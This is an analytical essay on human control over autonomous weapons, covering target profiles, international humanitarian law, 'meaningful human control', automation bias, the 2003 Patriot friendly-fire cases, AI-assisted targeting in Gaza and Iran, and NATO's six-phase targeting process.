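# Human control over autonomous weapons: control of targeting and the wider controls on lawful use

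## What human control is control of

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and apply force to targets without further action by an operator. One such weapon, the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Human control is one of the main aims they share, but they disagree about what people have to control. Some governments and campaigners focus on the moment when the weapon selects and strikes a target. Others include everything a state does to keep force lawful, from the political decision to fight, through orders, weapons testing and training, to the investigation of mistakes.

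Suppose a commander launches twelve loitering munitions, small armed aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors pick up a target, then dive into it and explode. The commander has set them to search a 20 km by 20 km square for six hours and strike any air-defence radar they find. Israel's Harpy works much like this. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the Harpy compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures and attacks the source of any match, without anyone confirming the choice.

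The commander here controls the kind of target, the 400-square-kilometre area, the six-hour period and the limit of twelve strikes. The commander does not know how many radars are in the area, which of them the munitions will find, when or where the explosions will happen, or who will be nearby. Someone can call a munition back only if it has a radio link and the link still works when it is needed.

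### Four objects of control

In this example, "control" can mean control of four different things, and a person may have a lot of control over one and almost none over another.

The most obvious object of control is the weapon's own motion and functions. Each munition has to fly, keep to its search pattern, avoid the other eleven and disarm itself when its time runs out. Engineers secure this control through design and testing, and a well-made munition is under control in their sense even if nobody can say what it will hit. Control in this sense leaves most questions about the use of force unanswered. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, accordingly leaves out weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation, or in locking on to a target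 that a person has already chosen.

An engagement is the use of force against one particular target. Each munition destroys itself when it strikes, so the mission can contain up to twelve engagements. To control an engagement, a person would have to choose the specific radar to be struck and be able to stop the strike. Nobody in the example does that before launch, though someone might afterwards if the link holds and they are watching.

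Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, and the main targeting rules apply to attacks. Lawyers dispute what counts as a single attack. Maya Brehm, writing in 2019 for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, reported that most commentators think an attack "as a whole" can include several applications of force, targets and weapons. On that reading, the twelve munitions could make up one attack. The ICRC instead treats each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. The commander would then be starting as many as twelve attacks with one order. A government that promises human judgement over "each attack" is therefore promising far more under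 the ICRC's interpretation.

Human control can also mean control of the state's use of force as a whole. An infographic from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), carried by Digital Watch, describes three levels of command. Strategic commanders turn a political aim into military objectives, operational commanders turn those into tasks, and tactical commanders direct the units and weapons. Long before the munitions took off, politicians had decided to fight, officers had written the rules of engagement, lawyers had reviewed the weapon, and intelligence staff had worked out which enemy systems were worth destroying. None of them picked the radar on the ridge, but they did shape what the munitions would do. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread in this way across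 many people at many points in the military targeting process, and that asking whether the operator controls the weapon may be the wrong question.

### Autonomy, target profiles and mission parameters

The weapons debate uses "autonomous" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to describe weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both define autonomous weapons this way, and the chair of the Geneva talks used a similar definition in a June 2026 draft. None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence, so a munition that checks radar pulses against a stored list qualifies.

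"Select" can mean choosing a category of target or choosing a particular target within it. Sari points out that in a case like the Harpy, a human chooses the category, such as air-defence radars, and the machine finds an instance of it. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon. Two governments can therefore honestly describe the same mission in opposite terms, one saying that humans chose the targets and the other that a machine did.

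The boundary of the category is also blurred. If an aircrew fires a missile at one radar whose position they already know, the missile's seeker improves the aim but does not select the target. The same missile may have wider settings that let the seeker home on any radar of that class within a search area, and with those settings it begins to count as autonomous.

In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes writes that a person using a traditional gun or bomb applies force to a "where and when", judging that the target is at a certain place and sending the shell or bomb there. With the weapons at issue, a person applies force to a "what". The commander describes a kind of thing, and the place and time of the strike depend on where and when the sensors detect it.

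That description is the target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking a target. A landmine has about the simplest profile possible. Moyes gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under a load of more than 10 kg, against 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine. The anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but a child or a goat also fits its profile. For radars, the characteristics are patterns of emission, so the munition cannot detect a radar whose crew has switched it off, and a decoy transmitter may match the profile perfectly. Moyes notes that designers face a trade-off, because a narrow profile misses real targets, while a crude one includes things nobody meant to hit and so requires the commander to be stricter about where to use the weapon.

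Mission parameters are the limits that people set before launch on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of sensor-fused artillery munitions, which search a patch of ground for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. That object could be a tractor or a school bus. But a commander positions the search area shortly before firing, and the munition soon explodes or disables itself. Article 36 reasons that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is in that area.

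The radar mission has the same kinds of limits, but they are much larger. Six hours is long enough for a mobile radar to drive into a village, or for a column of refugees to reach the radar. How much control the limits give therefore depends on their values and on how busy and changeable the area is.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three principles that bear most directly on the commander's order.

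The principle of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar qualifies by its nature, and its status will probably hold for six hours. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they are using it. This is why the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. The radar mission is therefore close to the easiest case. The remaining risk to distinction comes mostly from the target profile. A munition might dive on a civilian airport's air-traffic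 radar because its emissions resemble those of an air-defence radar.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage can change while the munitions are in the air. An enemy crew may park its radar beside a block of flats in the fourth hour, and the last radar in the square may matter little once friendly aircraft have flown through. If the strikes form part of a concerted attack on the enemy's air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to weigh each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack, but each strike must still be proportionate.

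The rules on precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. For the radar mission, this could mean studying fresh imagery, drawing the square away from towns, cutting the six hours to two, or picking munitions that an operator can recall. The commander is not excused from a precaution because the chosen weapon made it impossible. The ICRC argues that the law may require the commander to use another available weapon if it would leave time for a person to intervene and spare civilians.

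According to the ICRC, the commander must make these judgments at activation, for every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area and at any time in the six hours. It adds that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Sari doubts that the assessment can be completed at launch. The duty to verify applies to the particular object about to be hit, and knowing that radars as a class are military does not establish that this emitter is a radar. On Sari's view, nobody can complete the verification until something has identified that object. The two positions differ over timing, but under both the law applies to each individual engagement, including one in which no person takes part.

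### How "meaningful human control" caught on

The best-known phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", began in a criticism of British policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal provided the system properly assessed the principles of IHL and satisfied the rules of engagement. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted the two statements and called on the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

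Much depended on the last three words. Article 36 accepted that someone would always set certain parameters of a mission, but held that this alone was "clearly not sufficient". An operator also needed enough information about the target area and about why any specific object had come up as a target. A person had to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible had to answer for the result. One attack could include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon was carrying out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration of the target and its setting. Twelve munitions searching for radars in an empty desert might just pass that test, but they would almost certainly fail it over 400 square kilometres of inhabited country, because each radar would need to be considered separately.

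People soon changed the object of the phrase "meaningful human control" or left it out. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Controlling weapons is different from controlling individual attacks. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, many states welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) noted that the phrase was being used without an object and printed it as "Meaningful Human Control over ___?" By 2020, according to an infographic on Digital Watch, states had named several objects of control, including weapons, their critical functions (chiefly selecting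 and attacking targets), attacks, the targeting process and final decisions to use force.

The amount of control required was just as unsettled. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) imagined three states that all endorse the phrase. State X thinks a human must approve each action of the weapon, state Y wants a human who can watch and veto, and state Z thinks the original programming is enough. X would forbid the radar mission, Y's answer would depend on the radio link, and Z would allow it.

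Crootof thinks the vagueness is useful. International law rests on the consent of states, and they often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and argue about its content later, as they did with the right to life. Several states disagreed and called the concept too vague and subjective to add anything. UNIDIR observed that IHL already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But that term at least makes clear that suffering must be judged, and the argument is over how much is too much. "Meaningful human control" leaves open both how much control is needed and what must be controlled. Support for the phrase is therefore weak evidence that governments would permit or forbid the same missions.

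Two of the possible answers matter most. Engagement-level control is human control over selecting, aiming at and striking particular targets, including the power to stop a strike. Wider lawful-use controls are all the other measures by which a state keeps force lawful: political decisions, rules of engagement, weapons reviews, planning, training, command and investigation. It is an open question whether the wider controls can replace engagement-level control. Suppose that all the wider controls on the radar mission are in order: the war is lawful, the rules of engagement are sound, the munition has passed its review, the crew knows its limits, and investigators will look into any mistake. Something may still be missing if no person considered the radar beside the block of flats before a munition hit it.

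The other question is whether control over autonomous weapons differs in kind from control over other weapons. Artillery crews also seldom see what they hit, although someone has chosen the place and time of the strike. If the radar mission only widens this gap between the order and the explosion, the ordinary rules, applied with care, may be enough. But autonomous weapons may need a separate requirement if letting a sensor determine which object to destroy is a different kind of act.

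## Control when a target is selected and struck

A person with engagement-level control knows which object the weapon is about to hit and decides whether the weapon hits it. How long that person can still stop the strike depends on the weapon. A gunner cannot stop a shell after firing it, while the operator of a missile with a working radio link may be able to stop the strike until seconds before impact.

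The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a stricter test of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would happen in none of them without that order. In the case of the twelve munitions sent to hunt for radars over 400 square kilometres, the commander can probably ensure, by ordering the launch, that they hit something with the right emissions, but not that they hit the radar on the ridge. If its crew had switched it off for ten minutes, the munition might have flown on and found another. Cancelling the launch would have spared that radar along with all the others, so the commander can prevent the whole mission but does not control which radars it destroys.

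### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe a person's role in a strike in terms of a "loop", the sequence in which a weapon system detects an object, identifies it and fires. A person is in the loop if the weapon waits for their approval before firing, and on the loop if the weapon goes ahead by itself while they watch and can stop it. If nobody can step in after activation, people are out of the loop. The difference between being in and on the loop matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are tired, distracted or cut off by jamming, since the weapon will then hold its fire if the operator is in the loop but shoot if they are on it.

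These labels mean little until someone specifies the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, notes that "loop" can refer to anything from a strategic decision to a task carried out in real time, and that people's involvement can change during an operation. A colonel who approves the radar mission is in the loop for the mission but not for any of the strikes. If the munitions lose their radio link in the second hour, an operator who was on the loop is no longer on it, even though nobody has changed the plan.

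The roboticist Noel Sharkey set out a finer scale in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), adapting it from research on how people supervise machines. He had discussed it at more length in *Staying in the loop* (2016). Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots.

| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey's verdict |
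|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

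Levels 1 to 3 all keep a person in the loop, but Sharkey rejects level 3 as well as level 5 because of how people reason. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, which stress or hurry easily disrupts. Fast reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. Someone who glances at a screen and sees a man firing a rifle takes him for an enemy, though checking his surroundings might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats.

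At level 3 the program has already selected a target, and the easiest thing for the operator to do is approve it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for managing Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. The risk is milder at level 2, where operators may be tempted to take the top target on a ranked list. At level 4 the operator is also under time pressure, and the system attacks a doubtful target unless someone objects in time.

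### How much a person must know and be able to do

Sharkey concludes that a commander or operator needs full awareness of the target area when starting an attack, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental involvement, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. ICRAC had proposed much the same list in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that almost no weapon in history would meet these requirements. People have attacked without a real-time view of the target area since at least the catapult, and even a thrown rock cannot be called back. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition that most accepted weapons fail cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

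Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, looked instead at how people use weapons now and identified three components of meaningful control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that they use it lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its users, so that they can control it effectively. To show what the first component excludes, they describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and who therefore has almost no control despite firing every shot.

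Their objection is convincing against the demand for "full" awareness, which no soldier has ever had, but weaker against the demand for a way to stop the attack. A rock lands within seconds, close to where the thrower aimed it, so little can change before it hits. A munition that searches for six hours gives people and vehicles plenty of time to move, so being able to recall it is worth much more. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes (2021) note that control over some existing weapons is already limited, and they leave open for negotiators how much authority current practice should have.

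The three components also concern the decision to use a weapon, which may cover many engagements. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries that by 2015 had defensive systems to shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft under human supervision. They consider these systems to be under meaningful control, although nobody presses a button for each target. People set the rules, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off. The commander of the radar mission might also have meaningful control, given good maps, a well-tested munition and a sound understanding of how it behaves. A weapon can therefore satisfy all three components without anyone having engagement-level control.

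The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start from three roles that a person should fill. As a "fail-safe actor", a person catches errors that the engineers did not foresee. In tests, image-recognition systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes a soldier would not make. Even a machine with a better average record than soldiers could therefore make a terrible mistake that a person would have stopped. As an "accountability attractor", a person is someone a court can hold responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and if a weapon does something nobody expected, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have a defence. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that decisions about human life come from a being capable of moral judgement.

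How much control these roles require depends, in their view, on the weapon and its use. They propose "if-then" rules whose conditions cover what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions:

- A veto at level 4 might be enough for systems that only defend against objects such as incoming shells and missiles.
- Approval at level 3 might be enough for targets that planners chose in advance, or in deserts and on the high seas where there are no civilians.
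- Loitering, machine learning and swarming would all count in favour of more control.
- Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on area and time were so tight that each strike could still be traced to a person's choice.

A salvo of missiles fired at one specific line of tanks would pass, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because the person who fired them chose those tanks. The radar mission would fail. Britain's Brimstone missile would also fail in the mode that lets it search a designated "kill box" for targets, though Amoroso and Tamburrini call this case borderline. The Royal Air Force found the early Brimstone, which had only an autonomous mode, incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

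This scheme is more workable than Sharkey's because it does not rule out every system that protects a ship from missiles. But it allows the weakest form of supervision in the situations where the supervisor has the least time.

### Ten seconds to judge

A missile flying at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, would reach a ship about 29 seconds after the ship's radar detected it at 20 kilometres. If the defensive system needs 10 seconds to track and classify the object, and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, a person has about 10 seconds to judge whether the object is a hostile missile and to act.

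Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Situation | Time left for a person |
|---|---|
| Missile at 700 m/s, detected at 20 km | about 10 seconds |
| Same missile, detected at 15 km | about 3 seconds |
| Same missile, detected at 12.6 km | none |
| Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 20 km | about 49 seconds |

Even these figures overstate the time available, because they are based on the interceptor meeting the missile at the ship's side. To destroy it 2 kilometres out, the crew would have 3 seconds less in the first case. If four missiles arrive together and one operator has 10 seconds to consider them in turn, that leaves between 2 and 3 seconds per missile.

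Ten seconds can still be enough for an operator to hold fire if they know that a friendly helicopter is due back from that direction. It is too short to ask another unit what it can see or to work out why the computer classified the object as it did. What the operator can do therefore depends heavily on what they already know when the symbol appears on the screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

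Even crews with more time than this have fired on their own side. In one well-documented case during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement when they fired.

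The inquiry found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on all such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. One of the codes that the battery could have used to recognise coalition aircraft had not been loaded. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would have turned and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

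On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

Sharkey uses these shootdowns, which he misdates to 2004, as an example of operators having to veto an attack quickly. The British findings do not fit that description well. The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, so they were closer to approving a target at level 3 than to failing to veto one at level 4, and the shortage of time was only one of the causes. The case is still evidence that human approval does not guarantee human judgement.

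John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated that American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. The units engaged friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,000 sorties, but real missiles were so rare that even this tiny error rate made a substantial share of the apparent threats friendly. A crew trained for a mass missile attack would have expected real missiles to be common.

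The Board noted that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

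Hawley traced the problem further back, to what he and his colleagues called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated the tasks they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to whether people could do those tasks. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not cover this. The Army's inquiry called the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

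Most of these causes lie outside the minute in which the Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado. Classification criteria, rules of engagement, flight routes, radio codes and training all belong to the wider controls on lawful use, and better ones might have saved the aircraft without changing the crew's formal power to decide. The case also shows a problem with allowing looser supervision of systems that defend only against objects. The Patriot was used in that war to stop missiles, and it killed people because it mistook aircraft for missiles. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini allow such exceptions only in a well-structured setting, and the crowded airspace over Kuwait would be hard to describe that way.

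Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study military technology, argued in 2021, based on air-defence systems and their accidents, that decades of added automation had left operators with too little time and too little understanding of the systems to question particular targeting decisions. In their view, human control over those decisions had often become meaningless in practice, and militaries' acceptance of this was quietly setting a standard for other weapons.

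### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people sometimes trust a machine too much, but not how often. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that measured this in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a few visible features. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the image obscured.

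After answering, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described some as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

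The results suggest that a little familiarity with AI can make people more willing to defer to it. However, the rate of switching includes people who sensibly accepted good advice, so it does not by itself measure automation bias. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, and they had to give their own answer before they saw the adviser's. An operator who sees a target already marked as hostile does not get that chance to form an independent view, so the experiment may well understate how much a machine's suggestion influences operators in a real control room.

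People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule telling operators to distrust the computer would not have helped in that case.

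### AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Human approval can become nominal even where no autonomous weapon is involved. Several militaries use programs that search intelligence data and suggest people or places to attack. These programs are not autonomous weapons, because a person approves the target and someone then orders the strike. They correspond to level 2 on Sharkey's scale if the person chooses among several suggestions, or level 3 if the person approves a single one.

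The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the military knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

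The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the legal definition.

Kahn and colleagues do not fully accept either account. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before accepting a target, which was a matter of the rules of engagement. The public evidence on how long officers took consists of anonymous testimony and an official denial.

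If Kahn and colleagues are right, the number of seconds an officer spends checking each target may not be the main problem. Suppose commanders accept as a target anyone the program rates as at least 90% likely to be a militant, and the ratings are accurate. Of the people rated at 90%, one in ten is not a militant. An officer who spends ten minutes rereading the same data may be no better at identifying that person. To correct the error, the officer needs different information, such as a recent sighting or a source the program did not use, and the authority to reject the target.

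Some reporting on the 2026 war between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other covers the speed of targeting, but much less covers the judgement involved. Citing a Bloomberg report from March 2026, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. Kahn and colleagues call such tools a key part of how American forces were able to attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. They also cite general American policies meant to ensure human oversight of force, including a 2023 Defense Department directive, but these policies don't show how carefully anyone examined a particular target in Iran.

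Faster delivery of information also doesn't prove that commanders thought less. If the number of strikes had stayed the same, it could have given them more time for each one. The time available depends on how many targets each person reviews. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty officers each working one twelve-hour shift would have more than 14 minutes. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. The smaller team is much more efficient, but it also has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

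An officer's approval of a target is nominal if the officer would have given it whatever the target file contained. Neither a signature nor a low refusal rate can show whether approvals are nominal, since officers might refuse few targets because the program is excellent or because they are inattentive. One way to find out would be to put known errors among the program's suggestions during exercises and count how many the officers catch.

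### Better screens, better training and more time

People who have studied these failures closely generally still see value in human judgement. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. Hawley and his colleagues wanted soldiers, not the automated system, to make the final decision to fire. They also called for crews with more expertise, and the Board wanted simulations that included confusing and unexpected situations. The Army had drilled crews in routines, which prepared them badly for the one case in several thousand where the routine was wrong.

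The most direct recent evidence on training comes from Kahn and colleagues, who in May 2025 gave the aircraft-identification test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. For trials with incorrect advice alone, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

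That is a large difference, but the study cannot show that training caused it. The cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI than the public, and took the test three years later. They also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against the public's 52%, although the adjusted comparison accounts for this. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting a label. Trusting such a label is reasonable in an army whose testing is honest and relevant to the battlefield, and it is roughly what the Patriot crews did in 2003.

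The cadets were less likely than the public to follow a wrong suggestion, but they rejected correct suggestions almost as often, in 44.4% of trials compared with the public's 45.1%. In air defence, rejecting a correct suggestion can also be fatal, because the missile gets through.

Interface design might help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs got users to check the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a targeting program may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for users to catch. A sensible precaution would be to have operators record their own assessment before seeing the program's,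 as participants did in both experiments. This takes time, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

A provisional text from the diplomatic talks in Geneva in May 2025 included measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

How much such measures can achieve depends on the weapon. A team planning a strike on a building for the next day can check fresh imagery, ask for a second opinion and wait, but the crew of a ship under missile attack can't. Training will only help the crew make better use of the 10 seconds they have. To judge well in that time, they need other people to have already decided whether to switch the system on and what it may fire at, and worked out which friendly aircraft will cross its field of fire.

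## Control through military planning and targeting

Western armed forces make most of those earlier decisions in the targeting process, in which they set objectives, choose and vet targets, assign weapons, carry out attacks and assess the results. NATO doctrine divides the process into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) explains them with help from more than fifty practitioners, including planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists and legal advisers. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) examines where legal checks come into each phase, using an earlier edition of the doctrine.

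Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, on which every NATO member has a representative, decides whether to use force. It sets the political aims and any restrictions, and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then runs the campaign, and must ask the council before attacking anything outside the approved sets.

| Phase | Who decides | What they know | What they settle for later phases |
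|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Joint force commander | The council's aims, restrictions and target sets | Specific military tasks and measures of success |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff and advisers propose, the commander approves | Intelligence on how the enemy's systems work | A prioritised list of targets, and a list of places nobody may strike |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons planners | The target list and data on available weapons | Recommended weapons and an estimate of civilian harm |
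| 4. Decision and assignment | Joint force commander | The recommendations and estimates | Final approval, the unit that will attack, and the limits on it |
| 5. Planning and execution | The unit's commander and crew | Their orders and fresh local intelligence | The strike itself |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts and commanders at all levels | Crew reports, imagery and sometimes inspections on the ground | Whether to strike again, and changes to the objectives |

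The phases overlap, and staff often return to an earlier one when they receive new intelligence. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting work, so most of the people involved never handle a weapon.

### The radar mission in six phases

Suppose NATO is planning the mission in which twelve munitions search 400 square kilometres for air-defence radars. The council has approved air defences as a target set. In phase 1, the commander decides that aircraft must be able to cross the area safely on a particular night. This purpose matters later because destroying a radar that poses no threat to those aircraft would bring little military advantage to weigh against any harm to civilians.

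In phase 2, the staff study the enemy's air defences as a system, to learn which radars guide missiles and which the enemy could easily replace. According to Ekelhof, such analysis can take many months and should begin in peacetime, but governments find it politically awkward to prepare targets in a country they are not fighting. If war comes suddenly, NATO could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and then have to react to events. The staff also check that the intelligence is right and that each target is lawful, fits the rules of engagement and serves the commander's objectives.

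Suppose the staff have found four radars at fixed sites. Intercepted signals show that there are also mobile radars, but not how many or where. The staff can list the four fixed radars as particular objects, but can include the mobile ones only as members of an approved set.

NATO distinguishes deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know well enough to schedule or hold in reserve, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets that they have not yet located or did not expect. In a dynamic attack, people normally still go through a shorter cycle of six steps once the target turns up: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means positively identifying the object. In the "target" step, people consider the law, the likely harm to civilians and the danger to their own forces, and someone with the necessary authority approves the strike.

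Aircraft could bomb the four fixed radars, leaving the mobile ones to the munitions. A munition would then find a radar and dive on it without anyone carrying out the "target" step at the time. Any checks would have to take place before launch, and they could only concern radars of this type in this area.

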